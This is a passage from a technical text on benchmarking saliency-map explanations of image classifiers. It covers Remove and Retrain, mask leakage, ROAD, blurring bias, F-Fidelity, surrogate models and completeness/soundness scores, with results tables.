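Besides using a more natural fill, one can reduce distribution shift by training a network on masked images, so that holes are no longer unusual. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

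### How ROAR works

ROAR compares explanation methods on one dataset and one network design:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use each method to compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels of every image, say the highest 30 percent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, keeping the original labels.
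4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other percentages.

A method scores well if the new network's accuracy is low, which suggests that the removed pixels held information about the class that the network couldn't find in the remaining ones.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but a ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.5 percent. So about five sixths of the drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with masked images, and the rest from lost information.

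Another test used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 numbers were informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as numbers were removed, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 useless numbers were gone.

The full benchmark used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of food). Training from scratch gives a slightly different network each time, so Hooker and colleagues trained five for each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all. The table shows some of the results for Food-101, with lower figures being better. Accuracy on the original photographs was 84.5 percent.

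| Ranking used to remove pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge detection | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Gradients | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

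Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal on all three datasets, with small exceptions such as guided backpropagation at 10 percent. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, was often worse still. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares those maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, but left it to future work to explain why this helped.

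The opposite test, Keep and Retrain, keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. SmoothGrad did best on Food-101, with 83.3 percent accuracy when only the top 10 percent of pixels remained. Networks trained on either SmoothGrad's top tenth or its bottom tenth were almost as accurate as those trained on whole images, but a random tenth gave only 68 percent. It's hard to see how the pixels in both tenths could show so much more about the food than random pixels do.

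### What a ROAR score measures

ROAR scores an explanation method with a single accuracy based on the maps of thousands of images, so it can't show whether any one map, such as the one for the black sheep, is faithful. It also needs a map for every training image, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.

The new network may also use different evidence from the network that the maps explain. In the published reviews of the paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked whether ROAR would penalise a faithful map of a network that relied on an irrelevant clue. It probably would penalise such a map of the classifier that recognised horses by a small tag in the corner. If ROAR removes the tag from every photograph, a new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the map that correctly highlighted the tag gets a bad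 score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but the reverse doesn't follow. Accuracy can stay high even if the original network relied entirely on the removed pixels, because other pixels may contain the same information. They test removing several percentages of the pixels partly for this reason, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the pixels containing that information are gone.

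### When the hole gives the answer away

Retraining also lets the new network learn the label from the mask itself. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A faithful map highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with the mean colour in every picture. The new network can still learn that a blank patch on the left means "left". It then reaches perfect accuracy, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score.

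*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a useless method that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by the blank area, a problem the paper calls class information leakage, or mask leakage. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, as in Keep and Retrain, high accuracy counts in a method's favour, so this useless method gets a perfect score. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, the same leak counts against the method. SmoothGrad's results on Food-101, very bad in one test and very good in the other, are what we would expect if its masks revealed the class.

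Earlier papers had identified parts of the problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained network extra cues. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, found a similar leak in some explanation methods that train one model to select features and another to predict from the selection. The selecting model can encode its prediction in the choice of features.

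### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | D) is the same quantity when we already know D. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. We can count the information that the image and the mask together give about the class in either order:

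I(C; x′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

The two right-hand sides must be equal. Rearranging them gives the identity:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The outcome is all the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. Feature information is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image, so it is large when the mask is hard to infer from that image.

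In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information if both sides are equally common. The mask shows where the object was, so the mask information is 1. The remaining background adds nothing, so the feature information is 0. If the patch is plainly visible, the image already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is 0. The outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If a perfect fill makes the patch invisible, the mitigator rises to 1 and the other terms stay the same. The outcome is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and a retrained network can do no better than chance.

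A leak therefore requires an informative mask and a fill that lets the network recognise the mask. An evaluator can change the fill but can't do much about how informative the mask is, because a faithful mask often has to be informative.

The outcome is measured in bits, while ROAR reports accuracy. For two equally common classes, an outcome of I bits means that the best possible accuracy is at least (I + 1)/2, and it also sets an upper limit. At half a bit, for example, the best possible accuracy is between 75 and 89 percent. More information therefore nearly always means higher accuracy, though not in exact proportion.

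Rong and colleagues think a test should measure feature information. The name can mislead, because the term covers only the information about the class that the pixels add to what the mask already provides. If the mask alone determines the class, feature information is zero even when the object is still clearly visible.

### How much the masks leak

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes from the masks alone, with no pixel values. They made the masks with eight methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The most revealing masks, from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, gave almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full photographs.

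They then trained a small network to detect which pixels had been filled with the mean colour. It made almost no mistakes, so both conditions for a leak were present. Even a good map can cause a leak, because a map that traces a horse produces a horse-shaped mask. High accuracy after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a method missed the important pixels.

Zheng and colleagues provide separate evidence that retraining can make a test worse. They added increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps, so they knew in advance how the maps should rank. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary removal score had a correlation of −0.97 with the known order, where −1 is perfect. For ROAR the correlation was 0.63, so noisier maps generally scored better. They therefore fine-tuned the model on random masks, which don't depend on the explanation.

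*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because ROAR controls for distribution shift. That is an advantage, but retraining with a plain fill also lets the model learn the label from the mask's shape.

### From noisy linear imputation to ROAD

To make the mask harder to recognise, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours count twice as much as the four diagonal ones:

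missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 120 and the diagonal ones 180, the estimate is 2/3 × 120 + 1/3 × 180 = 140. When some neighbours are also missing, the program solves one set of equations for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise filled pixels as exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation. These pixels were much harder for their detecting network to identify.

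The new fill also made the rankings from the two removal orders more consistent. For each percentage, the researchers ranked the eight methods twice, once by their scores for removing the most relevant pixels first and once by their scores for removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the mean colour and retraining, and 0.61 with noisy linear imputation. Among the versions of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad moved from last place to first when the most relevant pixels were removed first. It came first with both fills when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

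Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the original disagreement, but their other results make this less certain. When they filled the gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask even better, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32. Without retraining, the correlation rose from 0.01 with the mean colour to 0.58 with noisy linear imputation. A network that never trained on the masks couldn't have learned what they reveal, so that improvement probably has more to do with distribution shift.

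The researchers next asked whether retraining was still necessary. With the mean colour, the rankings with and without retraining had little in common. Their correlation was 0.15 for removing the most relevant pixels first and 0.09 for the least relevant first. With noisy linear imputation, these figures rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test Remove and Debias, or ROAD:

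1. Rank the pixels of each test image with the method under test.
2. Remove the most relevant pixels and fill the gaps with noisy linear imputation.
3. Measure the original network's accuracy on the altered images.
4. Repeat for other percentages, and for the opposite removal order.

Evaluating integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also leaves the model unchanged, so it tests the network that the maps are supposed to explain. For anyone evaluating maps of a finished classifier, this may matter more than the time saved.

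Some distribution shift remains. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the half of the pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients.

| Fill | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Noisy linear imputation | 45.6% | 67.5% |

The new fill reduces the gap between the two networks from 60 percentage points to 22. The high correlations mean that methods tend to keep their rank, even though the accuracies still differ considerably.

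The results on Food-101, whose photographs are larger, were weaker. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in both removal orders. But the correlation between ROAD's two removal orders was −0.03, compared with 0.32 for mean-colour filling without retraining, so ROAD does not always improve agreement as it did on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often very close on Food-101, so small differences could change the ranking. They also doubt that perfect agreement between the orders is desirable, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

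Researchers still use ROAD. Kim and colleagues applied it to three ImageNet classifiers as a check against leakage. Their method, SIG, had the largest gap between the two removal orders on all three. Repeating the test with different random noise hardly changed the scores. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used ROAD on two vision transformers, recording the class probability instead of accuracy. The paper's own method preserved 80 and 83 percent of the original probability when only the top 20 percent of pixels were kept. The results from Rong and colleagues show only that ROAD's fill reduces leakage and masking artefacts, although *What Pixels Are Enough?* describes it as removing both.

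Redundant evidence is a problem for ROAD as well as ROAR. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which each example was a list of 64 numbers, averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. A single number was usually enough to identify the class. They mixed more and more noise into a correct explanation, but the results of ROAR and ROAD, both run with retraining, showed no difference.

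This is less damaging than it sounds, because all 64 numbers were equally informative and no order of removal was better than another. The noise distorted the sizes and signs of the saliency values, but tests based on ranking ignore both. Park and colleagues propose shifting the whole image in the direction the saliency map gives, then using a diffusion model to make it look natural again. They accept that removing pixels can be suitable for ranking them.

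### Blurred maps get better scores

A fill that hides the mask doesn't remove every effect of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before testing them. The blurring program had access only to the map, not to the image, the label or the network. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such processing can't add information about where the map came from:

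I(Z; blurred map | X) ≤ I(Z; original map | X)

X is the image, and Z is the network together with the explanation method. If the blurred map nevertheless gets a higher score, a higher score alone can't be evidence that a map contains more information about the network.

Song and colleagues prove with a two-pixel example that such an improvement is possible. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. The explanation ranks the first pixel higher in half the cases and the second in the other half, depending on Z. ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel, so the first pixel remains in half the cases. A retrained network is right in all of those and in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75 percent. If a program replaces every map with one that ranks the first pixel higher, the new maps contain no information about Z. But ROAR then always removes the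 first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50 percent, which is a better score under ROAR. The score improves only because the program happens to favour the right pixel, so the example doesn't show how often such improvements occur.

To test how often this happens, Song and colleagues tried nine kinds of map, including random ones and edge detection, on CIFAR-10, house numbers and birds. They removed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons in all. They processed the maps with either a slight Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest value in the 3 by 3 square around it.

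| Test | Improved by max-pooling | Improved by Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The table counts only the direction of each change, and Song and colleagues say that individual differences can be small. Grad-CAM was the clear exception, with inconclusive results. Its maps are already coarse, so further blurring changes them little.

Song and colleagues also measured each mask's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels mostly have the same value. Smoother masks scored better, and across the unprocessed maps, differences in total variation accounted for between 82 and 95 percent of the differences in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the percentage removed. A NeurIPS reviewer had suspected this kind of bias in 2019 and asked for a test with coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation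 by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) brought its own method's ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's just by smoothing the method's maps.

Despite these results, the better scores may be deserved, because the amount of information in a map is different from the quality of its ranking. Scrambling a map with a reversible code would preserve all its information about the network but make its ranking of the pixels useless. Blurring a gradient map discards information, but it can also improve the ranking by suppressing noise, since the pixels that matter to a network often lie close together.

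That defence doesn't work for random masks, which have no signal to recover. On the bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image, either as scattered pixels or as a single randomly placed rectangle. Retrained accuracy was 71 percent with scattered pixels and 28 percent with the rectangle. When they removed 90 percent, it was 62 percent with scattered pixels and 5 percent with the rectangle. Neither mask depended on the network, so the difference came entirely from the shape. This makes Hooker and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret, because their random baseline removed scattered pixels while their two best methods tended to remove whole objects.

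Song and colleagues still consider ROAR and ROAD usable. They recommend reporting total variation with the scores and advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone. Their evidence comes from images, and the bias may take a different form in text or other data. For images, a baseline of random rectangles would also help, as would repeating the comparison after applying the same blur to every method's maps. If a method's lead disappears after the blur, the lead may have come from smoother maps.

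## Scoring the explanation with a fine-tuned or a different model

Training a network on masked images makes its predictions on them more reliable, but the trained network is no longer the one that the map explains. ROAR has serious drawbacks because it trains a new network for every explanation method, on masks that can reveal the label. Random masks don't reveal the label because they don't depend on the image or its class, and a network trained on them once can be used to test every method. How much we can conclude about the original model depends on how much the scoring model differs from it.

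### Models trained to accept masks

If developers train a model on masked inputs and deploy that same model, the explanations and the tests both concern the model that people will use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) does this with RoBERTa, a language model, on 16 text datasets. Fine-tuning leaves half of the examples in each batch complete and masks a random share of the text, from none to all of it, in each of the others.

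Madsen and colleagues also check whether masked text has become in-distribution for the model. They record the model's internal activations on randomly masked examples, then test whether its activations on text masked according to an explanation could come from the same distribution. This test can detect a mismatch but can't prove there is none. The technique comes from computer vision, so evaluators of image classifiers could use it too.

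*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By this definition, a masking test could never show that a map is faithful to an ordinary classifier, which has not been trained on masked images. That seems too strict, because a map can be accurate whether or not anyone can verify it. The training requirement makes more sense as a condition for trusting the test.

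Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build the mask into an image classifier. One network produces a mask for each image, and a ResNet-18 classifies the image twice, with and without the mask. Noise with the same mean and spread as the image replaces whatever the mask hides. The two networks train together. Extra loss terms keep the masks sparse and smooth and make the ResNet process both versions of the image similarly.

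The mask can be faithful to one of the two predictions and not to the other. Formby and colleagues regard it as inherently faithful to the masked prediction, because the ResNet received only the masked image. The ResNet made the unmasked prediction from the whole image, so the mask's faithfulness to that prediction needs testing, like that of any other explanation. They ran insertion and deletion on 500 ImageNet photographs with noise as the fill, and compared their masks with occlusion (the sliding-window method).

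| Explanation of the unmasked prediction | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 57.20% | 18.66% |
| Learned mask | 57.46% | 16.01% |

The insertion scores are nearly equal. The masks did better on deletion, but the mask network had trained with this kind of fill, and the masks were compared only with occlusion. Occlusion also found the most important pixels earlier, with steeper curves over roughly the first 20 percent.

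Faithfulness by nature has limits even for the masked prediction. The masks are soft, so parts of the image with low mask values can remain faintly visible. Networks trained together can also use the mask as a code, the leak that Jethani and colleagues found. In their most extreme example, a method classified handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy from a single visible pixel, whose position signalled the digit. Training the ResNet on complete images as well probably makes such a code less useful, but none of Formby and colleagues' five experiments tests for one. A simple test would be to train a separate classifier on the masks alone.

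They suggest comparing the two predictions for each image. If the predictions differ, something outside the mask probably influenced the unmasked one. If they agree, the visible region was enough for that answer, but the unmasked prediction may still have relied on something else, such as a second cow outside the mask.

The design lowers accuracy somewhat. An ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 70.2 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 69.8 percent for the unmasked predictions and 68.0 percent for the masked ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 75.5, 73.8 and 67.0 percent.

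### Fine-tuned copies of a finished classifier

Someone evaluating saliency maps of an existing classifier can't redesign it, but can fine-tune a copy and run the test on that. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each photograph into 16 patches, remove one patch at a time and record how far the raw class score falls. The result is the rank correlation between these drops and the total saliency in each patch. They change the classifier very little, only fine-tuning it before the test on images half of which have one random patch missing, so that training includes the kind of hole the test creates.

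Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 percent on complete ImageNet photographs, and from 41.9 to 54.0 percent when the most damaging patch was removed from each photograph. After fine-tuning, the choice of fill hardly affected the ranking of the methods, though it can reorder them in an ordinary deletion test. The ranking with the mean colour had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and 0.96 with the ranking for blur.

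Hesse and colleagues also checked how closely the fine-tuned copy resembled the original ResNet-50. The two models' probabilities for the target class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and VGG-16, which has a different architecture. Their Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.193 between the original and VGG-16. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed little, although a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start would be a stricter comparison than VGG-16.

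The fine-tuned copy can differ more from the original for other networks. BagNet-33, which classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, had the best score, 0.80, compared with 0.25 for the best standard method on ResNet-50. But fine-tuning also raised BagNet-33's accuracy from 64.2 to 68.4 percent, so the score applies to a noticeably altered model. Removing a single patch also can't show how important its evidence is when another patch contains the same evidence.

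F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, allows larger removals. With its usual settings, it works like this:

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on the correct labels, removing up to 10 percent of each training image's pixels at random.
2. For each test image, remove a random half of the pixels inside the explanation's mask, but never more than 10 percent of the whole image.
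3. Check whether the copy still gives the correct label, and average the result over 50 random selections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the pixels outside the mask.

The two scores are differences in the copy's accuracy:

FFid+ = accuracy on complete images − accuracy after removals inside the mask

FFid− = accuracy on complete images − accuracy after removals outside the mask

FFid+ should be high and FFid− low, as with Fid+ and Fid−. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the mask covers 4,000 of them. Half of the mask would be 2,000 pixels, but the cap limits the removal to 1,000, or a quarter of the mask. The same cap applies to the 6,000 pixels outside the mask, so at least 90 percent of the image always stays visible. A low FFid− therefore means that the copy can do without some of the pixels outside the mask. It doesn't show that the highlighted part is enough, because the test never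 keeps only that part.

Under ideal conditions, FFid+ can also show how much of the image contains the evidence. Suppose 3,000 equally important pixels matter and the map ranks them all first. As the evaluator enlarges the mask, FFid+ rises until the cap takes effect at 2,000 pixels and stays level until 3,000. It then falls because the random removals include more and more irrelevant pixels. Zheng and colleagues found roughly this pattern with coloured digits of known size. This use of FFid+ requires a map that ranks the pixels correctly, which is usually what the evaluator is trying to establish.

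### The test with deliberately degraded maps

Zheng and colleagues compared F-Fidelity with other scores using the same kind of noisy maps with which they tested ROAR. Each comparison used an established method's original maps and five increasingly noisy versions of them. A good score should rank all six by noise level. One of the other scores was robust fidelity, which was developed earlier for networks that process graphs. Like F-Fidelity, it removes random parts, but it uses no fine-tuning and no cap.

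The table shows the correlation between each removal score and the correct order, using masks that cover 5 to 95 percent of the image. As before, −1 is perfect, and a positive value means the score favours the noisier maps. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Images, network and starting maps | Fid+ | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
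| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, transformer, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

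When the evaluators removed pixels outside the mask instead, all four scores ranked the maps perfectly in every row.

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the others in every row, but robust fidelity matched it in five of the seven without changing the model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing only a random part of the mask. F-Fidelity was clearly better in the other two rows, though its ranking was still far from perfect, and some of the improvement that the paper attributes to fine-tuning may come from the cap. Robust fidelity is worth trying first because it tests the original classifier.

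The degraded-map test assumes that the starting maps are at least partly right, since adding noise to a useless map doesn't make it less faithful. This is a modest assumption for most methods. A bigger problem is that noise also changes the mask from one compact area to scattered pixels. The extra damage from removing scattered pixels may be why Fid+ gave better scores to the noisier Grad-CAM and LayerCAM maps on CIFAR-100.

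For smooth maps, a program that measured only graininess could probably rank all six versions correctly without running the classifier. The test therefore shows that a score can detect noise, but not that it would detect a clean, smooth map of the wrong object. Moving a map sideways would be a useful additional way to degrade it, because the mask would keep nearly the same shape.

### Copying the original's answers

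Hesse's and Zheng's groups both fine-tune on the correct labels, which can remove the mistake a developer wants to understand. For example, a fine-tuned copy of the classifier that found a cow among the sheep might answer "sheep", so testing that copy couldn't show why the original answered "cow".

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, avoid this by training the copy to reproduce the original's answers, right or wrong. The copy receives a random selection of patches and learns to match the probabilities that the original gave for the complete image. They call the copy a surrogate. With perfect training, its output would be:

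surrogate's output = average of the original's outputs over all images containing the visible patches

The surrogate can therefore use visible patches to predict what the hidden ones contain. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a probability of 1 when a certain tag is in the corner and 0 otherwise, and a fifth of all horse pictures have the tag. If the corner is hidden and a horse is visible, a perfect surrogate gives "horse" a probability of about 0.2. The visible horse has raised the surrogate's output, although the original classifier ignores horses. A surrogate trained to copy the original's answers reproduces its mistakes, but may rely on different evidence.

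### A different model as judge

Jethani and colleagues propose training an evaluator, EVAL-X, independently of the original classifier, to predict the correct labels from images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because EVAL-X never trains on an explanation method's masks, it can't learn a code hidden in them. But its accuracy measures how much the visible pixels reveal about the correct label, not which pixels the original classifier used.

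Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to test the visual explanations of two vision-language models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. These models answer questions about pictures and can zoom in while they reason. Each zoom adds a crop of the picture to the model's written reasoning. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the question, the crops and their coordinates, and counted the crops as sufficient if it answered correctly.

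The researchers also tested the models directly by replacing the crops with others from the wrong parts of the picture, leaving the written reasoning unchanged, and letting the model give its final answer. In a separate test, they kept the crops and inserted a mistake into the text. The table shows results on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. The third model is their own, trained to choose small crops that are enough for another model to answer the question.

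| Model | Its own accuracy | Crops sufficient for GPT-4o | Change in accuracy with wrong crops | Change in accuracy with a mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.00% | 59.41% | −1.05 points | −13.09 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43% | 40.98% | −1.64 points | −8.20 points |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 91.10% | 75.92% | −3.66 points | −17.80 points |

The GPT-4o results are good evidence about the crops because human annotators reached the same verdict on sufficiency in 91 percent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, ranked the three systems in the same order. Pixel-Reasoner often answered correctly when its crops didn't contain enough information for GPT-4o to do so. A reader who took those crops as the evidence for the answer would often be misled.

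But we can't tell from GPT-4o's answers whether a model used its crops. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient in 59 percent of cases, yet replacing them barely affected the model's accuracy. A faithful mask can also fail the test. If the classifier that recognised horses by a tag produced a mask showing only the tag, GPT-4o would probably not answer "horse". Sufficiency for GPT-4o is therefore a proxy for faithfulness, much like overlap with human annotations.

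The swapped-crop test is better evidence about the model, but a small change in accuracy doesn't prove that the crops had no influence earlier in the reasoning. The model still has the original picture, and any text it wrote after seeing a crop may already describe what was in the crop.

### Checking a substitute against the original

Before using a substitute to score maps, an evaluator should compare its predictions with the original model's on complete images. Similar accuracy is not enough, because two classifiers that are each right on 73 percent of the images can still disagree on up to 54 percent of them if they make their mistakes on different images. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, Zheng and colleagues report accuracies of 73.2 percent before fine-tuning and 73.1 percent after. They also measured agreement directly and found that it fell as they removed more pixels during fine-tuning,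 which is a reason to keep the removals small. Their transformer's accuracy fell from 50.3 to 46.9 percent, so fine-tuning had clearly changed its predictions.

Models that agree on complete inputs may still use different evidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short passages. For the typical pair, one model's outputs accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's. When the researchers removed one sentence at a time, the changes in one model's output accounted for only 45 percent of the variation in the other's changes. Part of the agreement on complete passages arose because both models knew the right answer, and the gap narrowed or even reversed when the researchers took this into account. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to compare models' responses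 to masked inputs as well as complete ones.

The evaluator can compare the two models by hiding the same small, random regions from both and calculating the correlation between the changes in their probabilities for the explained class. The masking has to be light enough that the original model stays accurate. Blacking out 5 percent of the pixels reduced the CIFAR-100 ResNet's accuracy from 73 to 57 percent, so a single small patch or a milder fill may be necessary. To judge how high the correlation is, the evaluator can run the same test on the original and a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

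If the two models predict different classes for a complete image, the evaluator can't use the substitute to test an explanation of the original's prediction. The evaluator should report how many images this affects and give both models' removal scores.

A substitute model that passes these checks may still differ from the original on heavily masked images. Comparing their outputs on those images wouldn't help much, because the evaluator doesn't trust the original's outputs there. It is safer to remove only a small part of each image in the test itself, as F-Fidelity does.

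## Checking whether a method can also justify a wrong label

A model may make the same prediction in a keep-only test as it did on the full image. This doesn't show that the highlighted pixels caused the original prediction if the same method can just as easily find pixels that produce a different answer.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a photograph of a bird from CIFAR-10. The classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They searched for a mask that would make the same classifier label the photograph "frog", then ran an insertion test on the mask with a grey fill. The probability of "frog", averaged over all mask sizes, was about 0.71. Their mask for "bird" scored about 0.90 for "bird", and anyone who saw only that result would have accepted the mask as a good explanation. A search for a "cat" mask in a photograph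 of a ship worked less well, but it still raised the average probability of "cat" to 0.18 from at most 0.00001.

The search exploited the classifier's existing responses. An optimiser that can grey out any pixel can arrange the grey and visible pixels into a pattern that the classifier responds to as if it were part of a frog. Researchers call such patterns mask artifacts. The classifier couldn't have learned to infer labels from the masks, as networks can in ROAR, because it had not been retrained on them.

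A mask can also change the answer by hiding evidence, without drawing anything. Suppose a classifier adds up the contributions of four pixels and answers "bird" if the total is positive and "frog" if it is negative. The contributions are +3, +2, −1 and −2, so the total is +2 and the answer is "bird". If a mask keeps only the last two pixels and the fill that replaces the others contributes nothing, the total is −3 and the answer is "frog".

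### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues propose two scores, completeness and soundness, named after properties of logical proof systems. A proof system is complete if every true statement has a proof, and sound if no false statement has one. Here, the statement is that the classifier assigns a certain label to the image, and the proof is the saliency map made for that label.

Let p be the probability of a label on the full image, and s the insertion score for that label, using the map made for it:

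completeness = min(1, max(s, 0.01) / p)

soundness = min(1, max(p, 0.001) / s)

Both scores have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. Completeness is low if the map fails to reproduce the label's original probability. Soundness is low if the map gives the label a much higher probability than it originally had. The evaluator calculates both scores for every label, takes the lowest completeness and the lowest soundness for each image, and averages each over all images. Completeness here is close to sufficiency and should not be confused with comprehensiveness.

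The two thresholds keep tiny probabilities from dominating the result. Any label with an original probability below 0.01 counts as fully complete, and soundness doesn't fall until s exceeds 0.001.

For the bird photograph, completeness for "bird" is about 0.90/0.99, or 0.91. Soundness for "frog" is 0.001/0.71, or about 0.001, which is nearly the worst possible score. Gupta and colleagues used a soundness threshold of 0.1 in some of their CIFAR-10 experiments. That threshold would give the same frog mask a score of 0.14, so soundness scores with different thresholds are not comparable.

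In their main worked example, a classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compared three sets of masks, two from their own method and one from a method that Phang, Park and Geras published in 2020. For this example they considered only these two labels and set both thresholds to zero.

| Masks | Insertion score, "desk" | Insertion score, "desktop computer" | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
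|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly smoothed | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weakly smoothed | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

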